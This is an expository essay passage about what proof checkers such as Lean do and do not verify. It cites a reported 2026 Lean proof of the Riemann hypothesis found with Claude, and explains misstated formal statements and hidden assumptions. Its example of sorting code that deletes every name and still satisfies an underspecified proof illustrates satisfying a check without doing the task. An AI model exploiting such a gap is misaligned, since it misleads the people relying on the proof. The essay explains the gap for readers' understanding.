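For some outputs, a computer can check each step instead of the reader. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, which Alpöge had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was released as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A person reading one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need about eight years to finish. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and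 Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed it with computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Lean's checker rejects any step that doesn't follow from the rules. Confident prose, fatigue and the expectation that the next step will be fine don't affect its results. Default acceptance is therefore no longer a problem for the 17 million lines, provided that the checking software works. Independent checks reduce the risk of a fault in that software.

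People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what it should. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood cases, the zeta function equals zero only at inputs with a real part of exactly 1/2. Suppose somebody accidentally restricted the formal statement to inputs with a real part greater than 1. The function is never zero there, so the statement would be true, and Lean would accept a short, correct proof that had no bearing on the Riemann hypothesis.

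Someone also has to check what the proof assumes. Lean lets users add assumptions and leave steps unfinished, and it can list both. A reader needs to check that list, the final statement and the definitions the statement uses. Checking these is much less work than reading the proof, and for a famous problem many experts will do it. For an obscure result, people may skip reading the statement once they see that Lean has accepted the proof.

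The same gap between a formal statement and its intended meaning appears in proofs about software. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for code that sorts a list of names, and for a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name would pass, because an empty list is never out of order. The programmer should also have required the output to contain the same names as the input. Unlike a few tests, a proof covers every possible input, but only for the properties that somebody thought to specify.

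Raters mostly judge advice, explanations and factual claims, which a proof checker such as Lean can't verify. Lean could confirm that 1898 is two years after 1896, but a person or program would still have to read a source to find out when krypton was discovered.
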